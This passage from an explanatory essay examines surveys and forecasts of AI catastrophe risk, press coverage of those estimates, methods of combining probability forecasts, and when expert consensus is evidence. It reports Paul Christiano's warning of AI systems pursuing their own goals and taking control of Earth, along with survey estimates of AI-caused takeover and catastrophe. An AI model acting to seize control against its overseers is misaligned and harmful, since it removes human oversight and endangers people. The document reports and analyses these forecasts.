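Several sceptics thought their own figures worryingly high, and one objected to being called a sceptic because they considered themselves concerned about the risk, so 0.12% shouldn't be read as indifference. The project suggests that a few more weeks of discussion wouldn't have produced a consensus, but it had only 22 participants, chosen for their disagreement, so it can't show how most experts would respond.

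### LEAP's panel

The XPT and the adversarial collaboration happened once. LEAP surveys the same people about once a month, asking five or six questions each time, and plans to repeat some questions every year. Its first survey was in the summer of 2025.

Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed much-cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. They also invited people from TIME's lists of influential figures in AI and accepted recommendations. The lists had about 4,000 names, and 339 experts, roughly one in twelve, completed at least one of the first three surveys.

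| Experts | Number |
|---|---|
| AI policy researchers | 119 |
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| Staff of AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| Total | 339 |

The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and good written explanations. They typically spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

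This group is more senior than ESPAI's and has a very different mix of experts. More than half are economists or policy researchers, who may know more about governments and markets than about how AI systems work. But the four kinds of expert gave similar answers to the early questions, so the mix probably mattered little there.

Some groups were much more likely to join the panel than others. Murphy and colleagues found ties to effective altruism among 14% of the people on their original lists but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the lists but 8% of respondents. The team corrected for this by raking, which barely changed the main results. Raking, a standard method in opinion polls, gives extra weight to members of under-represented groups until the panel matches the list on several characteristics at once.

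That is reassuring about the early surveys, which covered subjects such as electricity use, investment and drug discovery, but less so about catastrophe. The team counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as tied to effective altruism, and these people could differ from their colleagues far more on catastrophe than they do on electricity use. Raking also can't correct for differences in opinion among people who have the same recorded characteristics.

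The institute will resolve some questions by polling the panel itself, because outside data can't settle them. For instance, a question on the pace of AI progress asks what share of panelists will pick each of three scenarios in 2030. Readers can easily mistake that share for the scenario's probability.

Surveying the same people again also shows whether they change their minds. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040, then rated it again nine months later. They used a ten-level scale of technologies, on which level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If each survey had used new respondents, a shift like this could have come from a change in who answered.

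### The ninth wave

LEAP's ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists answered for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the median expert:

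| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the later dates. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

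To get an overall probability from the table, a reader has to decide how likely each world is. Someone who gives the rapid world a 20% chance and the slow one 80% would put the risk by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. A headline that reported only the 10% would omit that it applies to the rapid world. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave an unconditional 12% for nearly the same event, so LEAP's experts appear somewhat less worried, but they are different people from a wider range of fields.

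Experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI, and the median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every path to disaster. That makes the division a little artificial, since a war in which both sides use AI could be attributed to AI or to other causes.

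Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

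These answers are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study's. LEAP's probability of such an event by 2031 is roughly 15% (a quarter of 62%). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Delphi panel gave 18 separate risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, and the Delphi threshold for deaths was a million, not 50. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one being catastrophic would be 85% or more. The real discrepancy is smaller because the risks overlap heavily and the Delphi definition also included intangible damage, such as to democratic norms. Still, asking about risks one at a time probably raises the total, much as naming a mechanism raised ESPAI's estimates.

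The same wave covered slower harms. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts also gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

### A Millennium Prize problem, fourteen months later

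Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less for 2030, and a quarter gave 50% or more.

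On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines of code, written so that a computer can check every step. Two organisations responsible for the proof-checking software and its library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

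The median expert gave the event one chance in five of happening by 2030, and in the ordinary sense it happened fourteen months after the survey. LEAP's question is still unresolved, because it resolves only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the question to resolve, five specialists must also agree that AI's part was important and probably indispensable. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation.

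The panel's score for 2030 could therefore depend on how quickly the institute accepts the proof. If acceptance comes in time, a forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64. If it takes seven years from publication, as it did for the one problem solved earlier, the same forecast gets an excellent 0.04, even though the proof existed in 2026.

Some panelists had anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says he put only 2% on 2027 because of the two-year wait. He gave 40% for 2030, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said that a solution to one of the problems might be a year and a half away. He suspected that the fine print had lowered other people's forecasts. If he was right, the 20% was partly a forecast of what a committee would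 do, and it understates how likely the experts thought a mathematical solution was.

One surprise can't discredit a forecast of 20%, but the panel has underestimated AI progress in other forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before that survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours. Together with the XPT's misses, these results are a fair reason to give LEAP's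 rapid-progress column more weight than the panel might.

### Five forecasts, three answers

Suppose five panelists give the probability of some catastrophe as 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%.

Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The five panelists' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.036, which converts back to a probability of 0.036 / 1.036, or about 3.5%.

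So the same panel can be said to see a risk of 3.5%, 5% or 13.2%, and the choice matters more when one of the answers is extreme:

| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0% | 5% | 13.2% | 0% |

The mean is the right rule if you think one of the five panelists has the correct probability but have no idea which. High answers affect it strongly. The panelist at 50% contributes 10 of the 13.2 percentage points, while the mean barely changes if the most sceptical panelist says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. Murphy and colleagues also cite a result that averaging several well-calibrated forecasts produces one that is not well calibrated, so the mean can be a poor guess even when every panelist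 is well calibrated.

The median ignores how far each answer is from the middle. This protects the result from typing errors, jokes and people who exaggerate to make a point, and Murphy and colleagues report that the median does well across many kinds of forecasting. But that distance can carry information. If the panelist at 50% has seen a dangerous experiment that the others haven't, the median discards that information. When a question has several possible outcomes, their medians also may not add up to 100%, so LEAP averages the answers to such questions.

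The geometric mean of odds treats disagreement as ratios. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, and going from 10% to 50% multiplies them by nine, so it gives the two steps nearly equal weight. That makes sense if people reach their estimates by weighing evidence, since a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds. But it also assumes that panelists mean their small numbers literally, and the experiment in which graduates' estimates fell sharply when they answered in the form "1 in X" is a reason to doubt that. A single answer of 0% also makes the combined estimate zero, whatever the other panelists answered.

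All three rules can also give a combined probability that is too close to the background rate. If the panelists start from the same background rate and each has separate evidence for a higher probability, the combined probability should be higher than a typical panelist's, and may be higher than anyone's. In practice, most panelists have read the same papers and used the same models, and nobody knows how much of their evidence is separate.

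### When to leave the disagreement in

The adversarial collaboration shows how a single number can misrepresent a divided panel. The mean of the two groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, but neither figure describes either group's view. The median of all 22 people would be worse, because with 11 on each side it would fall between the most worried sceptic and the least worried expert. Adding two more sceptics would move it into the sceptics' range, so it depends too heavily on whom the organisers invited to be presented as a finding about AI.

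When answers fall into separate groups, it is better to report each group's median and size, along with what the members disagree about. When answers are spread more evenly, the median and the range of the middle half are usually enough. For the Millennium Prize question, the summary would have been that experts gave a median chance of 60% by 2040, with the middle half of answers between 30% and 81%.

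As with the 1977 climate poll, readers also need to know whether the spread comes from each expert's own uncertainty or from disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues separate the two by treating the total variance as the average variance of each expert's own forecast plus the variance of the experts' central estimates. Across the early questions that allowed this calculation, 49% of the total came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. If nearly all of it had come from individuals' own uncertainty, more discussion would probably have achieved little, and new evidence would have been more useful.

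When a decision needs a single number, whoever uses it should check whether the rule for combining answers changes the decision. A government that would act on any risk above 0.05% can use any of the rules, since all five invented panelists gave higher answers. One of the real sceptics took a similar view, writing that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. But a government with a threshold of 4% would act if it used the median or the mean, and would not if it used the geometric mean of odds. Its choice of formula would then determine its policy, so it would do better to look at the five answers and ask the panelists at each end to explain theirs.

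## What press coverage does to expert opinion

Experts' probability estimates usually lose detail at several steps before they reach the public. The survey team reduces hundreds or thousands of answers to a median, someone writes a summary, a journalist picks one figure from it, an editor writes a headline, and readers repeat the headline to each other. The earlier versions are usually still available, so a patient reader can often find where a mistake was introduced, and it isn't always in the journalist's article.

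### Where the errors come in

The median respondent to the 2023 ESPAI gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Grace had warned against misreading this as "5% of researchers expect extinction". The mistake is easy to make, since it only swaps a probability for a number of people, but it describes a very different field. If 5% of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest gave it no chance, the median would be 0%. Scientific American reported the result correctly in one short sentence, saying that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

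The headline on that article, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", was less careful than the line below it, which claimed only that the survey "may have been biased". The article contains reasonable objections to the questions and the funding, but no evidence that Grace's team misreported the answers. It quotes Grace and four critics. Only one of the critics, Tim van Erven, had taken the survey, so the article represents its 2,778 participants with one who regretted answering.

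The headline of an Intelligibberish article about the UCL survey, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, has a similar problem. It omits that the survey asked for the one thing that worries researchers most, although the article quotes the question correctly and the line under the headline refers to their "top concern". The article also reports that 78% of the experts in Severin Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is hard to reconcile with only 3% of researchers worrying. It repeats the mistaken 21% for instrumental convergence from the abstract of Field's paper, an error that a journalist who read only the abstract couldn't have noticed.

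When the Forecasting Research Institute published the first LEAP results in late 2025, it wrongly announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of panelists would pick that scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected its wording after a reader pointed out the error, but an automatically generated summary under the announcement still presented the 23% as a chance.

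The share of the panel that a panelist expects to call progress rapid equals the panelist's own probability of rapid progress only in special cases, for example if everyone on the panel will agree in 2030 about what happened. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance that the world will be so clearly transformed that 95% of the panel will call progress rapid, and a 90% chance that the outcome will be less clear and 15% will. The expected share is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%, although the panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance.

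### News events and famous names

Expert opinion is hard for newspapers to cover because it changes over months or years, while editors want something that happened today. Companies constantly supply such events. In 2018, researchers at Oxford examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry. A third were based on industry sources, nearly twice as many as on academic ones. An opinion survey is news only on the day its organisers publish it, which is one reason reporters reduce the whole result to a single figure.

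Reporters also return to the same few people. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) examined news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States and found that a very small number of high-profile scholars received most of the attention. Coverage of business leaders is also concentrated. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring, covers 12,000 articles published in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%.

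According to Tech Policy Press' *interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, 67% of the people the New York Times quoted about AI worked in the commercial technology industry. The Times typically used industry insiders as its experts on what a technology could do, and tended to present people from universities and non-profits as sceptics or contrarians regardless of what they argued. This is decent evidence of a preference for conflict, because a reporter who needs someone to oppose a company's claim can present a professor as the opponent.

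It is harder to say whether heavy reliance on industry sources makes coverage of AI's dangers more or less alarming. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three American dailies, found a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. But some people in the industry give very high estimates of the chance of disaster, such as Amodei's 25%.

Alarming stories attract more readers, which gives editors a reason to print them. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a 2023 post by Steve Rose, a Guardian writer, who said his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as the companion article on best-case scenarios. This is one pair of articles in one newspaper, and Rose later deleted the post, so the example shows only that the effect can be large.

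### Equal space for unequal camps

Reporters who can't judge a scientific dispute often quote both sides and give them similar space. The best-known study of this habit, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined newspaper coverage of climate change. It searched the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal for articles from 1988 to 2002 containing "global warming", and found 3,543 after excluding opinion pieces. It then sampled every sixth article in date order, 636 in all, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

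| How the article treated the human contribution | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case that it exists | 20 | 6% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on the case that it exists | 120 | 35% |
| Both sides, with roughly equal attention | 179 | 53% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on doubt | 21 | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared this with the IPCC's reports, which attributed part of the warming to humans, and concluded that balanced reporting had become a form of bias. In 1988 and 1989 most articles had emphasised the human contribution. Balanced accounts became the most common from 1990, by which time the subject had become more political and a small group of sceptics were regular sources.

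Their finding is more convincing for the later years than the earlier ones. They treated the IPCC's reports as the scientific view and didn't measure what individual scientists thought. In the polls that Stewart and colleagues compared in 1992, on average only 58% of scientists chose the most popular answer when asked whether the evidence already showed human-caused warming. A journalist who quoted both sides in 1991 was therefore describing a real division, but by the end of the decade, quoting both sides made a small minority look like half the field.

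They also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent approaches. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem in reporting on the science, but objects that this part of the study confuses what science has found with what people ought to do. The objection is right, because a voter can accept every IPCC finding and still prefer a voluntary scheme.

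Giving opposing views on AI equal space can mislead readers about expert opinion, depending on the claim. Between 38% and 51% of ESPAI respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. An article that quotes one researcher who puts the risk at 10% or more and one who puts it lower therefore represents the respondents quite well. But equal space would badly misrepresent them in an article about whether machines will probably take over within three years.

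### Christiano's three years

That last claim made the news in November 2026. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had defended ESPAI against worries about nonresponse, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) quotes him at length in *Driverless*. In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He found it hard to say how high the risk was, but thought it was "something like a coin flip" if companies kept developing AI as fast as possible.

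A week later he was a guest on a podcast. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a figure for the next year alone, and a larger one in case developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Within days there were several versions of his view in circulation:

| Headline or title | Closest statement by Christiano |
|---|---|
| Wells: AI will "probably kill most of us" | In a takeover, it is "reasonably likely" that many people would die |
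| Constantin: takeover risk next year "at about 10%" | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" |
| EconoTimes: near 50% over three years "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps" | A coin flip over three years if development continues as fast as possible |
| Patel: AI able to overthrow the government could be 12 months away | A one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down |

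EconoTimes' headline, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), is the best of these because it includes the deadline and the condition. Constantin's headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), makes a rough comparison sound like an estimate, though the article has the full quotation. Wells's headline is much stronger than the passages at the top of his article. Christiano did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely cause of death can have a probability well below 50% if there are many other causes.

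Reporters also chose different credentials for him. Constantin's headline called him an OpenAI board member, although he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. *'Sock puppets'*, Shivaune Field's (2026) Forbes Australia report on the lecture, called him a former OpenAI researcher. Both descriptions are true, but the first makes his warning sound as if it came from inside the company, while the second makes it sound as if it came from someone who had left.

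None of this shows how many experts agree with him. The nearest estimates from groups are far lower:

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, if development continues as fast as possible | AI takeover | Three years from November 2026 | About 50% |
| LEAP's median expert in 2026, if progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 1% |
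| The XPT's median AI expert in 2022 | Nearly the same catastrophe | By 2030 | 0.35% |
| Median of the 11 worried experts in 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| ESPAI's median respondent in 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | Within 100 years | 5% |

Some of the gap exists because the two estimates cover different outcomes. LEAP's catastrophe requires mass death, so a takeover without it wouldn't count. But even if only half of all takeovers killed a tenth of humanity, a 50% chance of takeover would imply a 25% chance of LEAP's event, which is 25 times the panel's median. The dates also matter. LEAP's survey closed in June, and Christiano told his audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who followed the field closely. The panel might give higher answers now.

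So Christiano's estimate is well above those of typical experts, and journalists could have told their readers so in one clause. He could still be right, since he has worked on the problem for years, unlike most ESPAI respondents, and forecasting panels have underestimated how fast AI would progress before. A story about his lecture reports a well-informed person's judgement, but it is very poor evidence of what the field believes. Constantin reports him admitting that one of his views isn't widely held, but that view was that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. A hurried reader could easily think he meant the 10%.

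The title of Kauk's paper on language models, from the same month, also included 10%, which was the models' median answer to ESPAI's question with no deadline. Someone who remembered only "AI risk, 10%" from both headlines would have combined a researcher's rough figure for one year with the chatbots' median for all time.

### What AI news is about

The largest recent count of AI news articles suggests that extinction does not dominate the news, although people who think it gets too much attention often claim that it does. Intelligibberish, for example, describes existential risk as "dominating media headlines". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out 16,312 that reported a harm or possible harm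 and sorted the harms into categories.

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
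| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category has about 1,180 articles, just under 3% of the AI articles collected. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found AI in around 10% of stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026. If the 3% still holds, about three news stories in a thousand discuss existential risk from AI.

These figures are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the same harms into a plainly wrong category. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so free outlets are probably over-represented. The collection also ends two years before Christiano's lecture.

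Counting articles also ignores how many people read each one. Rose's worst-case article drew five times as many readers as its companion. If stories about extinction had the same advantage over other stories about AI's harms, 7% of the articles would get about 28% of the readers. That could be why extinction seems to get so much coverage.

The results depend heavily on how a study categorizes articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a different scheme on 12,385 articles from six countries. In the United States, 20% of the articles fell under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". This figure can't be compared directly with the 7%, because the category covers systems that are merely unreliable as well as rogue AI. The examples also differed by politics. Left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-leaning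 ones about machines that might wipe out humanity. The 27-country study found a similar but modest difference, with existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

Newer studies also find that major newspapers mostly cover the present. *Disappointment or hype?* reports that the three dailies it studied emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the New York Times and Wall Street Journal most often discussed effects on society and the economy. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian paper between 2020 and 2023. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three, and reporters tended to treat AI as unavoidable but its effects as undecided. Counts of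 main topics would miss the effect of one dramatic comparison in an article about chatbots at work, which may stay with a reader longer than the rest of the article.

### Which academics write for the newspapers

Experts also write for the press. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three researchers divided the articles among themselves and coded each by whether its core argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential long-term risk, or no risk.

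Academics wrote 31 of the articles, more than any other group, and eight of those were about long-term risk. People from industry wrote one article about long-term risk, mixed teams from industry and universities wrote two, and politicians and campaigning organisations wrote none. The breakdown by discipline appears to count authors rather than articles, since it adds up to 53.

| Discipline | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
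|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Social science | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 4 | 5 | 4 |

All four entries for mathematics and long-term risk refer to the same person. A Swede who followed this debate would have come across a few worried mathematicians, economists and philosophers, but no worried computer scientists. They might naturally have concluded that people who understand the technology aren't concerned about extinction.

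That conclusion would be shaky. An author who writes about biased facial recognition hasn't taken a position on extinction, and neither have most authors of technical papers. The numbers are small, co-authors probably agree with each other, and only one person coded each article. Swedish computer scientists may also differ from the worldwide field. But if they resemble ESPAI's respondents, many of them would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and none of them argued for that view in these newspapers.

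Press coverage probably overstates how likely and how near experts think disaster is, because the individual estimates that make headlines, such as Christiano's 50%, tend to be much higher than survey medians. It probably also understates how many experts are at least somewhat worried. The phrases "only 3% worry" and "a 5% chance" leave out the roughly four in ten who put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and the computer scientists among them did not appear on the Swedish opinion pages.

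### A way to measure the distortion

These comparisons are loose because a share of articles isn't a share of experts. A proper test would compare the experts in the news with a survey of the same population on the same claim:

distortion = share of quoted experts who hold the view − share of surveyed experts who hold it

The researchers would start from a survey question, such as whether there is at least a 10% chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. In ESPAI, 41% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. The researchers would then collect a random sample of articles and identify every quoted person who had published at the conferences ESPAI draws on. They would separately count quoted company executives and campaigners who had not. Two coders would independently judge whether a reader would think each person's estimate was above 10%, below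 10%, or unclear from the quotation. Finally, the researchers would write to the quoted people and ask for their actual estimates.

Suppose they find 120 quotations that take a position, from 40 different people.

| Group | At least 10% | Share | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | – | 41% | – |
| The 40 quoted people, asked privately | 16 of 40 | 40% | −1 point |
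| The same 40, as the coders read their quotations | 18 of 40 | 45% | +5 points |
| All 120 quotations | 84 of 120 | 70% | +25 points |

The distortion is 29 percentage points, and the table shows that most of it comes from quoting worried experts more often. Reporters picked a fairly typical group of experts and made them sound only slightly more worried than they were, but they quoted the 18 worried people nearly five times each and the other 22 fewer than twice each. An editor could fix most of this by asking reporters to call experts they haven't already quoted. If the largest jump had been between the survey and the private answers, the main problem would have been the choice of people, and if it had been in the next row, the main problem would have been careless or selective quotation.

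How unclear quotations are counted can change the result completely, so the researchers should report how many there were. If the coders had set aside another 80 as unclear, counting all of them as below 10% would lower the share from 70% to 42%, almost the same as the survey's 41%. Small differences also mean little, because with only 40 people, chance alone could move a share by about 15 points either way, and nonresponse could have moved the survey's figure by perhaps 10 points.

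Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI. Bruinsma and colleagues did part of it by recording the authors' disciplines, but they had no survey of Swedish computer scientists to compare them with.

### Experts guessing what other experts think

Experts read the news too, and they can misjudge what their colleagues think. The 2022 survey that asked computational linguists about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war also asked them to guess how their colleagues would answer. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language technology, but the average guess was that 47% would. Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks and underestimated how many thought that linguistics and other disciplines had something to contribute.

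The most likely explanation is that the advocates of scaling were highly visible in 2022. Their models were impressive and widely discussed, while people who doubted that scale would be enough had no comparable product to show. If so, researchers judged their field by its most prominent members, as newspaper readers do. Such a false impression can persist because people who think they are in a small minority have a reason to keep quiet.

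Something similar may happen with AI risk, in either direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) begins by claiming a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the Center for AI Safety's statement, remarks by Yoshua Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Musk, and ESPAI's finding that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Only the ESPAI figure comes from a survey of a defined group, and 62% of that group gave less than 10%. The claim could still be true, since someone who puts the risk at 5% may well call it significant, but the survey result doesn't establish it. A researcher who had read only "Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse" would probably underestimate how concerned the field is.

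Grace's team could find out which mistake is more common by adding one question to the next ESPAI, asking what share of the other respondents will put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The answers would be easy to score, since the true share would be in the same data.

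## When agreement among experts is evidence

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, specialists agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A survey answered by every specialist would have measured that consensus accurately, but the specialists would still have been wrong. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria that cause ulcers and cured himself with antibiotics. He and his colleague Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

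Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* gives several unrelated reasons why the mistake lasted. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and its author had much higher standing than the theory's supporters. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Drug companies were also selling patented antacids that patients had to keep taking, whereas a course of antibiotics would have cured them.

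Someone who can't judge a question directly can still ask whether the experts who agree on it are competent on that exact question, whether they reached their views independently, whether different kinds of evidence support those views, and whether the experts share a stake in the answer.

### What a second opinion adds

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how much a newcomer should trust a view because many experts hold it. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, the thousand add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Learning that an expert believes a claim should multiply the odds that it is true by a likelihood ratio:

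ratio = P(expert believes it, if it is true) / P(expert believes it, if it is false)

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and an expert would believe it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. The expert's belief doubles the odds, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. A second expert's agreement can raise the probability further, by an amount that depends on how that expert came to agree.

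| Second expert | Agrees with the first if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the view separately | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Checked the first expert's reasons | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Usually copies the first expert | 90% | 90% | 67% |

Experts can talk to each other and still add evidence, as long as they would sometimes have caught a mistake. *When experts disagree*, a 2006 reply to Goldman, argues that his principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even followers may add some evidence. If a hundred doctors each choose a specialist to rely on and most choose the same one, their choices are evidence that the specialist is good, even if none of them has checked the diagnosis. Goldman's ratio can allow for this, because such followers would be less likely to agree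 with a specialist who was often wrong.

Few of ESPAI's respondents had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines. Many of the rest had presumably picked up a view from colleagues or the news without checking it, so they belong nearer the bottom row of the table than the top.

### Explaining a consensus

Miller counts agreement among experts as evidence if shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Experts may also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because agreeing is useful. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and that the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

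Miller proposes three conditions for ruling out such explanations. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their key terms. Different kinds of evidence must all seem to support the conclusion, and the experts must not be ignoring contrary evidence. The experts must also differ socially, for instance in who pays them. He illustrates the last condition with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, which several kinds of studies support, but all of them were partly funded by tobacco companies.

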